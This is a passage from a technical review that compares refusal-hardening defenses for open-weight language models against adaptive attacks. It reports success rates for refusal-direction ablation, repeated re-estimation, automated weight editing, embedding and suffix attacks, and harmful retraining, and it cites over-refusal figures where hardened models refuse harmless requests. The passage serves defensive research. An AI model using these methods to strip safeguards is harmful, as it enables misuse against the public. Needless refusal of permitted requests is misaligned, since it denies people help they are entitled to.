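Simko and colleagues compared the objectives by what each one requires of the activations. Circuit breakers and RepBend both keep harmless activations near their original values and move harmful ones away from theirs. RepBend also gathers the harmful ones together. Neither explicitly separates the new harmful activations from the new harmless ones, so Simko and colleagues added this requirement using a triplet loss, a tool from face recognition:

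loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

An example a must be closer to a "positive" p than to a "negative" n by at least the margin m, as measured by the distance d. For a harmful example, p is the average of the new harmful activations and n is the example's own original activation. For a harmless example, p is its own original activation and n is the average of the new harmful activations.

Suppose the harmful activation is again (3, 4), the new harmful average is (5, −3), and the margin is 5. When the example has moved to (5, 0), it is 3 from the average and about 4.5 from its original position, so the loss is 3 − 4.5 + 5 = 3.5. At (4, −3), those distances are 1 and about 7.1. Since 1 − 7.1 + 5 is negative, the loss is zero and the pushing stops. The margin thus prevents the runaway pushing that RepBend risks.

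A second version adds a form of latent adversarial training. During training, a small attack module inserted at a random layer learns to make the model give harmful answers, so the defense is trained on activations that resemble those of a successful attack.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger variant of GCG. For the embedding attack, the researchers ran six configurations on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful reply to each. The HarmBench judge's verdict tends to depend on the first words of a reply, while StrongREJECT is more fine-grained.

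| Defense | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with attack module | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

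The judges' scores differ most when a defense makes the model's output garbled. Against circuit breakers, the embedding attack succeeded on 90.2% of requests by the HarmBench judge's count but 29.3% by the other judge's. Many replies began by complying and then turned into nonsense, which the HarmBench judge still counted as harmful. An attacker can't do much with such a reply, so the lower figure is closer to the practical risk.

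The embedding attack's measured success rate against RepBend depended heavily on the effort put into the test. Yousefpour and colleagues reported 3.3% on Llama-3-8B, and Simko and colleagues, using the same kind of judge, later reached 73.2%. Most of the gap comes from trying several configurations, since no single one exceeded 37%. The choice of configuration could also reverse the ranking of the defenses. By the StrongREJECT judge, one configuration succeeded on about 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers.

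Both triplet versions look better than their predecessors, but the margin is small for a test of 41 requests, where 4.9% is two successful attacks and 12.2% is five. Simko and colleagues tested their own defense and warn that trying more attack configurations could raise the success rate. Protection was also weaker on Mistral-7B.

They also give no guarantee against attacks on internal activations, and clustering could conceivably help such attacks. If all harmful activations sit together, far from the harmless ones, an attacker can get a clear direction by subtracting one group's average from the other's. But removing that direction would not return the activations to their original harmful form, so finding it may be of little use.

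The triplet models stayed close to the original on general ability. RepBend's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 49.1%, and its score for written answers on a test of truthfulness fell from 46.4 to 2.1. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported that the average over eight benchmarks fell only from 67.1 to 65.9, but an average can hide a failure on one kind of task. None of Simko and colleagues' benchmarks for general ability measures over-refusal.

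### What circuit breakers cost harmless users

Zou and colleagues checked for over-refusal using 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. They considered this modest, since Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

A few days after the models came out, the research group Confirm Labs published *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), with a much less favorable result. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, the share that Llama-3-8B refused went from 4% to 38.5%. Two later papers also measured the cost while testing their own methods. One was by Yousefpour and colleagues. For the other, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, retrained circuit breakers with added examples of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.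 These are the refusal rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Harmless requests | Tester | Original | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Zou and colleagues | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| OR-Bench | *Breaking Circuit Breakers* | 4% | 38.5% |
| XSTest | Yousefpour and colleagues | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless part | Yousefpour and colleagues | 8.0% | 47.6% |
| XSTest | Lu and colleagues, retrained | 6.8% | 23.6% |
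| OR-Bench | Lu and colleagues, retrained | 8.0% | 36.0% |
| OKTest | Lu and colleagues, retrained | 9.0% | 27.7% |
| PHTest | Lu and colleagues, retrained | 13.7% | 52.0% |

The unchanged refusal rate on XSTest is the weakest evidence here, because XSTest was in the public model's retain set. On other requests that sound harmful, refusals rose by between 19 and 40 percentage points. The rise on WildChat is small because few ordinary requests sound harmful. Confirm Labs repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests and found a similarly small rise, from 5.5% to 9%. Many refusals in that test were unrelated to safety. Claude, for example, often declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, so Claude is a poor standard for judging this kind of caution. On OR-Bench, Claude 3 Opus refused only 9% of requests.

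Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* disagreed about how much this matters. One thought it reasonable to refuse an oddly worded request, such as one for help installing a programming language "without unauthorized access". The Confirm Labs tester gave an example that is harder to defend, in which the model refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". The tester suspected that the model had begun to react to alarming words instead of judging the whole request. Another participant objected that this couldn't be the full explanation because the model also recognized harmful requests without such words. The tester still called the method "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

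Circuit breakers' tendency to refuse harmless requests looks less unusual when compared with other defenses. Xie and colleagues tested 200 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench on Llama-3-8B and found that it refused 16.5% with circuit breakers and 39.5% with ordinary refusal training. However, the inclusion of XSTest again favors circuit breakers.

More seriously, part of the defense's robustness may come from this caution. Lu and colleagues provide the best test of this. They found that the activations for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how a drug damages the body, lie close to those for harmful answers, so rerouting the harmful ones disrupts the harmless ones too. To counter this, they added a third loss that pushes the activations for these borderline questions to a right angle with those for refusals.

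On Llama-3-8B, this brought refusals on OR-Bench from 36.0% back to 8.0%, the same as for the undefended model. Three multi-turn attacks succeeded about as often as they did against circuit breakers alone (16.5%, 1.0% and 10.0%, compared with 16.5%, 0.5% and 10.0%). They should have succeeded more often if the robustness had come from indiscriminate refusal. On Mistral-7B, refusals fell from 55.0% to 10.3%, and each attack's success rate rose by one or two percentage points.

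Yousefpour and colleagues retrained a circuit-breaker model on Llama-3-8B that refused 10.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 47.6% for the public model, and was almost as robust. This also suggests that the public model's robustness didn't depend much on its extra refusals. However, the retrained model's training data came partly from WildJailbreak, which probably biases the comparison in its favor. On Mistral-7B, the retrained model also refused less, but its average attack success rate was 19.2%, compared with 11.7% for the public model, so extra caution may partly explain the public model's robustness there.

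## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the hardened model

Most tests so far were run by each defense's own designers, who rarely tailored an attack to how the defense works. In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues compared several defenses on Llama-3-8B under attacks that re-estimate or search on the hardened model itself. They used publicly released versions of the older defenses and added their own, the decoy defense. The comparison is therefore an independent test of the older defenses but not of the decoy defense.

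The attacker in these tests has the hardened weights, knows about the defense, and can change the model's activations or edit its weights. The attacker has no copy of the original model and doesn't retrain the hardened one. Muhamed and colleagues set these limits because most people who remove refusals from open models use ready-made tools that work without training the model.

### The decoy defense

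In each of nine layers of Llama-3-8B, the decoy defense takes over one neuron that had little effect on the output. This neuron reads a, the extent of the activation along the refusal direction, and adds a decoy vector of length

s × βa² × σ(βa)

Here s and β are constants, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With both constants at 1, a harmful request with a = 3 receives a decoy of length 8.6, and a harmless request with a = 0.5 receives one of length 0.16. The harmful request's refusal signal is 6 times as large as the harmless one's, but its decoy is about 55 times as long. An attacker's difference in means therefore lies mostly along the decoy, and the model can usually still refuse after the attacker removes that direction.

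The defense depends on this nonlinear response. Muhamed and colleagues also tried linear edits, including one that deliberately relocates the refusal direction by rotating it to a new angle. Repeating the usual subtraction on the rotated model recovered the direction and brought attack success back to 68%. Attack success was even higher against two other linear edits, at 86% and 92%.

Random decoy directions aren't enough either, since ablation still succeeds on 72.3% of requests. The defense therefore optimizes the directions on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts while the rest of the model stays frozen. Three terms in the objective reward refusals of harmful prompts, unchanged answers to harmless ones, and refusals that survive a simulated attacker who re-estimates the direction. A fourth term makes the reply start with a refusal, because the model otherwise learns to begin by agreeing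 and then refuse mid-sentence. Ablation succeeded on 43.2% of requests without the simulated attacker, on 41.8% without the fourth term, and on 1.8% with all four terms. One run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor.

The simulated attacker estimates the direction only once. The defense has no such practice against someone who keeps going.

### Three attacks on the same models

The first attack estimates one refusal direction per layer on the hardened model and removes them all. The second repeats this for up to eight rounds, keeping the earlier removals in place, and is scored by its most successful round. The third is a public tool that automatically edits the model's weights. It tries 200 versions of the edit, and the table gives the success rate of the best one. The last column shows how many harmless but risky-sounding requests from XSTest each model answered before any attack.

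| Defense | Single re-estimate | Repeated re-estimation | Automated weight editing | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 73% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoy | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

The second column uses one judge model and the other two attack columns average three, which may be why the undefended model scores lower in the second column. The decoy's 65% also comes from a version with eight groups of decoy neurons. That version allowed 0.1% under a single re-estimate and 22.7% under weight editing, so the overall pattern is the same. The whole percentages suggest that the test used about 100 requests. If so, the gaps between 58%, 60% and 65% are too small to rank the defenses.

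Repeated re-estimation succeeds on most requests against all four defenses, although the first column alone would suggest closure. Attack success rose fastest against circuit breakers, from 0% in the first round to 32% in the second and 75% in the third. This is relocation in the practical sense, because the same kind of attack works again once the attacker looks for the directions that refusal now depends on. The success rates can't show whether hardening moved refusal to new directions or made the model rely more on directions it already had.

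ReFAT is the clearest case of displacement. It protects strongly against a single ablation, but weight editing succeeds only 3.4 points less often than on the undefended model, and the weight-editing tool's results vary by about 3 points between searches. Latent adversarial training shows the same pattern, with an attack success rate of 6.8% under a single re-estimate and 82.3% under weight editing. Both kinds of attack remove a direction, but the weight-editing tool can edit some layers more strongly than others, while ReFAT's training simulates removal throughout the model.

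RepBend held up against weight editing, with an attack success rate of 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that its training spreads refusal across many weights, which makes it hard to edit out. A less favorable explanation is that the tool removes only one direction per layer. RepBend resists a single ablation about equally well, but when the attacker removed several directions, the success rate reached 58% in the seventh round. RepBend therefore resists this tool, but perhaps not weight editing in general.

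The best of these three attacks succeeds on 85.3% of requests against ReFAT, 75% against circuit breakers, 65% against the decoy and 58% against RepBend, compared with 88.7% with no defense.

### The quality of the attacked model

An attack that removes refusal may also damage the model. Muhamed and colleagues scored the output after every round of re-estimation on MT-Bench, the conversation test, which runs from 1 to 10. Their figures make it possible to work out the capability-constrained success rate at different quality thresholds:

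| Defense | Any quality | Quality of at least 6 | Quality of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| RepBend | 58% | 58% | 43% |
| Decoy, eight groups | 65% | 65% | 28% |
| Decoy, eight groups, tuned separately | 75% | 52% | 31% |

Circuit breakers offer no protection on this measure. After three rounds, the attacked model answers 75% of harmful requests and scores 7.11, down from 7.73 before the attack. The decoy and RepBend make the attacker accept a worse model or a lower success rate.

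ReFAT's score falls from 7.37 to 2.46 in the first round and never gets back above 4.40. At ReFAT's 60% peak, the score is 3.46. This damage does not affect ordinary users, because they run the model without the ablation. The damage does protect against re-estimation, but weight editing gets around it. The researchers flagged edits that greatly changed the model's behavior on harmless prompts, but they did not flag the successful edit of ReFAT.

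The first round also damaged RepBend and circuit breakers, lowering their scores to 4.00 and 5.40. In the second round the scores rose to 8.29 and 7.19, although the attacker had removed more of the model. The low success rates for a single ablation therefore partly reflect damage that disappears when the attacker continues. The recovery is hard to explain, especially because 8.29 is higher than RepBend's score before the attack.

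Other attacks on the decoy gave mixed results. When the attacker removed many directions at once instead of in rounds, success against the one-neuron version rose from 4% with one direction to 29% with eight and 79% with 32, compared with 80% on the undefended model. Using more prompts to estimate a single direction didn't help. Success stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of prompts of each kind grew from 32 to 1,024, so the decoy biases the estimate in a way that more data won't correct. Attempts to find the decoy neurons and switch them off before ablating reached at most 17% success. But the designers chose these detection methods themselves, and they acknowledge that the neurons have unusual proportions that could reveal them. They describe a way to disguise the neurons but didn't use it in the models they tested.

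### Conflicting scores for the same defenses

ReFAT does much worse here than in its designers' tests. The table compares the two sets of results on Llama-3-8B, with the original model before the hardened one.

| Test | Yu and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.1% → 4.4% |
| GCG (optimized suffixes) | 27.1% → 13.3% | 27.7% → 30.6% |
| PAIR (reworded requests) | 29.9% → 11.5% | 55.1% → 30.0% |
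| Harmless requests answered | 97.2% → 97.6% | 94.8% → 60.4% |
| MT-Bench | 7.24 → 6.98 | 7.89 → 7.37 |

The teams used different requests and partly different judges, which could explain the gaps in the PAIR results. The over-refusal figures are harder to reconcile. Muhamed and colleagues tested on 250 XSTest requests, the size of the whole harmless set, so ReFAT's training data probably included some of those requests. That overlap should have raised the score. They also scored more strictly, counting partial refusals as refusals, which may explain some of the drop.

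The two teams more likely tested differently trained models. The results for latent adversarial training also suggest this. The released Llama-3-8B model answered 98.0% of the harmless requests in the test by Yu and colleagues, but the version tested here answered only 20.8%. Ablation, which had succeeded on 45.0% and 91.0% of harmful requests in two earlier tests, succeeded on only 6.8% here. A model that refuses four out of five harmless requests will also be hard to attack, so the 6.8% is weak evidence of how well the method protects refusal. The same caution applies, less strongly, to ReFAT's 4.4%.

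The other over-refusal scores look good, but circuit breakers had XSTest requests in their training data and refused far more often on other tests. A further edit easily repaired the decoy's small loss by removing a direction associated with mistaken refusals. This raised the share of harmless requests answered from 91.6% to 99.2% and left attack success almost unchanged.

### Attacks that reword the request

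Rewording requests still worked against every hardened model. PAIR succeeded on 55.1% of requests against the undefended model and on 30.0% to 43.6% against the hardened ones, a reduction of between a fifth and almost half. Its success rate against the decoy defense was 37.5%, in the middle of that range.

GCG's optimized suffixes fared much worse, with their success rate falling from 27.7% to below 4% against circuit breakers, RepBend, the decoy and the simpler triplet version. If all prompt attacks worked by lowering one refusal signal, as the argument for closure assumes, PAIR's success rate should have fallen too. Muhamed and colleagues think that rewording a request gets around refusal through the request's meaning. On ordinary models, though, Yu and colleagues found that PAIR also lowered the refusal signal, and that restoring the signal disabled the attack. Both findings are consistent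 with refusal being a chain of steps, in which a good disguise disrupts the first step and protecting the later ones helps little.

PAIR already worked on the original model, so hardening did not fix an existing weakness, and in a few cases it may have added a new one. Triplet training with the attack module raised the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 2.9% to 20.9%. It also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered without any attack from 3.8% to 25.6%. Circuit breakers raised this no-attack share to 11.3%. Some of these replies may start by complying and then become incoherent, and judges can mistake such replies for harmful answers.

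### Results on other models

Muhamed and colleagues also trained the older defenses on five more models and tested them with a single re-estimate. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | None | Circuit breakers | RepBend | ReFAT | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 7.4% | 0% |
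| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 81.0% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

RepBend, the strongest defense on Llama-3-8B, barely protected Mistral-7B even against one ablation. The decoy stayed below 10% everywhere. But the comparison favors the decoy, because the researchers tried 30 settings per model for it and about three to five for each older defense. They also trained circuit breakers differently from Zou and colleagues, applying the rerouting only in the later layers. So the older methods don't transfer easily to a new model, but a team with more experience using them might get better results.

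The attacks that scored zero against Yi-1.5-9B with circuit breakers did worse than plain requests. The hardened model answered 50.3% of harmful requests when nobody attacked it, up from 27.0% before hardening.

### Outside tests of circuit breakers and other defenses

Circuit breakers have had more outside scrutiny than the other defenses. Schwinn and Geisler used a better search to attack the input embeddings, raising the success rate from the 15.7% that Zou and colleagues had reported to 57.2% on Mistral-7B, and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3-8B. The rate reached 100% on both models when they generated 20 replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. They used the original judge and checked it by reading a sample of replies themselves, finding one false success among 20 and three missed successes among another 20.

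This attack's success shows that the low original figures came from a weak test. It doesn't show that the defense made anything worse, because the same attack also succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler consider this kind of attack unrealistic against a company's closed model, where outsiders can't set the embeddings, so it matters mainly for open-weight models.

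Attacks through ordinary text have also succeeded. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers for an attack in which a language model learned from feedback which prompts worked. Zou and colleagues had measured 7.5% for the PAIR attack on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, and Muhamed and colleagues later measured 32.1%. The tests used different requests and judges, but much of the rise probably comes from the greater effort put into the attack.

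Circuit breakers were one of 12 defenses in that study, which later appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Most attack success rates were above 90%. The lowest included 71% against the PIGuard filter and 76% against the MELON defense, though the MELON figure rose to 95% once the attack took account of how that defense works. The study also included a competition with more than 500 people. On a shared set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The people had many more attempts between them, but a failed automated search is still poor evidence of safety.

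According to the study, circuit breakers failed because they were trained on a fixed set of attacks. That explanation fits other defenses in the study, but Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful answers and used none of the standard attacks. A better explanation may be that the training never disrupted the internal representations of some harmful output.

### Longer retraining

The comparison on Llama-3-8B excludes attackers who retrain the model, although anyone with the weights can retrain it. Zloczower and colleagues asked whether defenses built to resist harmful retraining still work when the attacker retrains for longer.

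They applied six such defenses to four open models and retrained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. A judge scored the usefulness of the models' answers to other harmful requests from 0 to 1. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it began, by 0.372 on average. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, about when it rose in the undefended model, so the defenses often didn't even delay the attack by much.

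One defense, VAA, did withstand attack on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But VAA had lowered the model's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness still peaked at 0.363, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would gain little from a model this damaged, so a rise in harmfulness doesn't always mean the attack succeeded.

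Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and used a single harmful dataset. Their six defenses include none of the four in the Llama-3-8B comparison, though one of the six, Vaccine, also trains refusals under perturbed activations. On Llama-2-7B, Vaccine's score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while the model's general ability improved. This is a reason to doubt that hardening activations protects against retraining, but they didn't test ReFAT or RepBend directly.

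### Letting refusal go and falsifying the answer

*Fool's Gold*, a Microsoft paper from August 2026, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal. Its defense trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers once they do. The released model still refuses, but after ablation it describes a dangerous chemical or biological procedure with a critical element changed so that the procedure fails.

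Training does this by simulating ablation. The model learns to produce the falsified answers when the refusal direction is removed and to refuse as before when it is in place. To test whether behavior can depend on the attack in this way, the researcher ran a smaller experiment, training Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase either with or without simulated ablation. After training with the simulation, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of normal replies and 99.98% of replies after a real ablation. After training without it, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%, respectively.

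The full defense met its targets on seven of eight models. On those seven, a judge model rated 51% to 90% of the attacked model's answers as fatally flawed, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defense. On Gemma-4-31B, the defense raised the rate from 1.8% to 85.7%. Attack success rate would not show this effect, because the attacked models comply almost every time.

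The protection is weaker against someone who samples many answers and compares them. Combining 64 answers recovered a complete, correct procedure on 8.3% of the test prompts for Qwen3-14B, but on 62.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure comes from only 24 prompts. Retraining the attacked Qwen3-14B on answers from a different model cut the rate of fatal flaws from 83.4% to 29.5%. The defense offers no protection against prompts that get around refusal without editing the model, or if the original model is public.

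It also carries risks that refusal doesn't. A falsified procedure may be dangerous in a new way. An audit rated 6.9% of the defended model's answers as potentially increasing the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers. Someone who innocently downloads a modified copy could also receive confident falsehoods without knowing why.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Muhamed and colleagues don't claim that the decoy stops a determined attacker. They argue that making the easiest attacks more expensive has value, because most misuse of open models goes through those attacks. Even *The Attacker Moves Second* accepts a version of this for filters, which can still stop unsophisticated attackers. The reported costs allow a rough check. Each round of re-estimation takes about two minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so the cheapest route to each defense's worst result looks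 like this:

| Defense | Attack | Approximate time | Success | Quality afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 round | 2 minutes | 73% | 7.47 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 rounds | 6 minutes | 75% | 7.11 |
| Decoy, eight groups | 5 rounds | 10 minutes | 65% | 6.17 |
| RepBend | 7 rounds | 14 minutes | 58% | 6.62 |
| ReFAT | Weight editing | 30–60 minutes | 85.3% | Not measured |

The added time is trivial. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defense shouldn't count as computationally secure if a cluster of processors can break it within a day. A single processor can break these defenses within an hour. The attack also doesn't take much skill, since the rounds run automatically.

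The loss of quality is a more serious problem for the attacker. The attack lowers conversation quality by about 0.4 points on the undefended model and by about 1.5 points on the model with the decoy, where it also succeeds less often. But the attacker can switch to another model. A single ablation worked on 66.5% to 90.7% of requests across the other five models in the comparison when they were undefended, so hardening one model among many similar ones mostly leads attackers to use the others.

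Sharing weakens the argument further. Once one person has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, everyone else only has to download it. Muhamed and colleagues cite a count of more than 8,600 modified models with tens of millions of downloads. A deterrent therefore has to stop even the most capable person willing to publish, and an extra ten minutes won't do that.

The time required of defenders is more encouraging. Training one of the older defenses takes between 1 and 15 hours of processor time, while the decoy takes two minutes, or about an hour if the defender tries all 30 settings. A company that releases a few models a year can easily use either. A hosting site with thousands of modified models can't retrain them all, but it could add decoys to many of them. That would stop people who run a standard tool once and give up, at least until developers update the tools to repeat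 the estimate.

*Fool's Gold* instead shifts the attacker's work to checking answers whose errors have no visible sign. Training took about 30 hours for Gemma-4-31B. Even with a perfect way to check every value in 64 answers, an attacker would get a complete procedure on only 41.7% of prompts for Qwen3-14B. For a laboratory procedure, checking could take far longer than any of the attacks above, though the paper doesn't measure it in time or money. An attacker who already has another capable model to supply the missing facts has less work to do. The defense is therefore meant for the first release of a model that can do something no earlier open model could, when attackers have no equally good substitute.

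## Measurements of where refusal sits after hardening

To tell whether hardening moved refusal to new directions or left it relying on old ones, researchers have to compare a model's activations before and after hardening. Attack success rates can't distinguish the two cases. Only a few teams have made this comparison, mostly on small models.

### Latent adversarial training on Llama-2-7B

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues expected latent adversarial training to spread refusal over many directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, they compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the released chat model and two they trained further, one with perturbed input embeddings and one with perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4.

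For each version, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the activations within each pair. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of these differences, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If every difference pointed the same way, the first direction would account for 100%.

The team also ablated refusal directions from different versions and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. They read the replies themselves, because searching for refusal phrases had proved unreliable.

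| Version | Share of top direction | Share of next direction | Refusal, own direction removed | Refusal, released model's direction removed | Refusal, latent-trained model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

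After latent adversarial training, two directions account for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, up from 54% in the released model. The team had expected this share to fall.

Refusal didn't move to another layer either. When the researchers estimated and removed a direction at each layer in turn, layer 14 gave the most effective attack on all three versions. Within that layer, the direction shifted slightly in the latent-trained model. Removing the released model's direction left that model refusing 25.8% of requests, and removing a freshly estimated one lowered this to 16.9%. An attacker therefore gains about nine points by re-estimating, far less than against the DeepRefusal version with a removal probability of 0.3.

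The opening summary of the team's forum post, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation*, differs from the paper in describing refusal as "more distributed" after latent adversarial training and calling the resulting model the most robust of the three. Both claims have some basis, but the paper's word, "concentrated", fits the data better than "distributed", and the body of the post uses it too. The second direction grew from about 5% to 20%, so refusal now occupies two main directions instead of one. But the top direction also grew, and everything outside the top two shrank from 46% to 26%.

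Which version of the model is most robust depends on the attack. The version given latent adversarial training refuses most often when all three are attacked using the same refusal direction, but the version trained with perturbed embeddings does best by a wide margin when each is attacked using its own. The paper concludes that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction than the released model is. That conclusion rests on a gap of 3.5 points, which could be chance because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%).

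The 38.1% refusal rate overstates how hard the version with perturbed embeddings is to attack. Attackers can use any direction they like, and the latent-trained model's direction cuts the rate to 13.7%. The version with perturbed embeddings seems to have yielded a poor estimate of its own refusal direction. When each version faces the most effective of the tested directions, the refusal rates are 10.8%, 13.7% and 16.9%. By that measure, latent adversarial training helped a little, but all three versions refused fewer than one in five harmful requests.

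### R2D2 over the course of training

R2D2 keeps a pool of suffix attacks and refreshes some of them against the current model at every training step. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows Mistral-7B through 500 steps of this training and compares it with a second copy fine-tuned only on ordinary conversations.

The R2D2 model was tested in two ways. In the replayed test, suffix attacks were generated once and reused at every stage. The regenerated test ran two attack methods afresh against the model at three stages, with 400 harmful requests each time. Other measurements covered refusals of safe prompts from XSTest and three people's ratings of the answers to 60 harmless requests.

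| Training step | Replayed GCG | Regenerated GCG | Regenerated AutoDAN | Safe prompts refused | Harmless requests answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

The perfect scores at steps 50 and 100 don't show resistance to attack, because the model also refused every safe prompt. As it became more useful, it also became easier to attack, but replayed attacks revealed little of this change. At step 250, replayed attacks succeeded on 3.5% of requests, while regenerated ones succeeded on 41.5%.

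By step 500, regenerated attacks succeeded slightly more often against the R2D2 model than replayed attacks did against the copy with ordinary fine-tuning (57.8%). The researchers didn't regenerate attacks for that copy, so the comparison is loose. Zou and colleagues had found an R2D2 model far more resistant to GCG, so this run may understate how well the defense can work. It was short and trained a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights.

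To see what changed inside, Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that best controls refusal at each stage. They computed a difference in means at five token positions in many layers and scored each candidate:

score = R + C − D

R measures how closely safe prompts resemble refused ones inside the model after the researchers add the direction. C measures how closely harmful prompts resemble safe ones after the researchers remove it. D measures how much removing it changes the model's predictions on safe prompts. The researchers rejected any candidate direction with D above 0.10.

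Through step 100, the best candidate direction was in layer 23 or 24. By step 250, it was in layer 0, the first layer. This may reflect a change in which candidates qualify more than a move of refusal itself. The best score fell from 1.84 to 1.13 between those stages, and R fell from about 0.97 to 0.20, so the direction in layer 0 barely makes a safe prompt look like a refused one. Directions in late layers can still separate harmful from safe prompts, as Lan and colleagues point out, but they no longer pass the limit on side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved the best candidate to an early layer by step 50, without making the model robust.

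### What effective rank measures

Lan and colleagues also asked whether refusal had spread over more dimensions. They stacked all the candidate differences and computed the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the total squared strength that lies along the i-th direction. The value is 1 when one direction has all of the total, 2 when two directions share it equally, and about 1.22 when two directions split it 95% to 5%. In this experiment, the value stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 for both kinds of training, and a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total at every stage.

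This is good evidence that the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts stayed simple, but weaker evidence about refusal, because each row in the stack is an average over prompts. If hardening made different harmful requests depend on different directions, averaging would hide it, as in the two-coordinate example where harmful requests scatter evenly around the harmless average. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so late layers can dominate the total. For this reason, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares refusal directions across training methods, divides each layer's difference by the typical activation length at that layer.

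Rotation didn't explain robustness either. By step 500, the main directions had turned by up to 43 degrees under R2D2 and up to 53 degrees under ordinary fine-tuning, yet the R2D2 model resisted replayed attacks better. A large turn in the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that a model is safer.

### Removing the direction that R2D2 training left

The most surprising results come from removing the best direction, or the top three directions at the same layer, while the model faces the replayed attacks. At step 500, this had the opposite effect from ordinary ablation:

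| Removed from the step-500 model | Replayed attack success | Safe prompts refused | Harmless requests answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Best direction | 0.3% | 36.4% | 16.7% |
| Top three directions | 0% | 96.8% | 3.3% |

Removing the refusal direction eliminated refusal in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, but removing these directions from the R2D2 model increased it. One explanation is that R2D2 taught the model to refuse by default, and that these directions carry the information it uses to recognize a request as safe. Removing them from the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning had a much smaller effect. It lowered attack success from 57.8% to 48.8% and left refusals of safe prompts at 10%, so damage to the suffixes alone doesn't explain the effect in the R2D2 model.

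If this explanation is right, the new direction is not a relocated refusal signal. For attackers, relocation also requires that the same kind of attack works again, but removing this direction made attacks fail. The experiment doesn't rule out relocation, though, because Lan and colleagues removed directions at only one layer, chose them partly for having few side effects, and didn't try the usual ablation across all layers.

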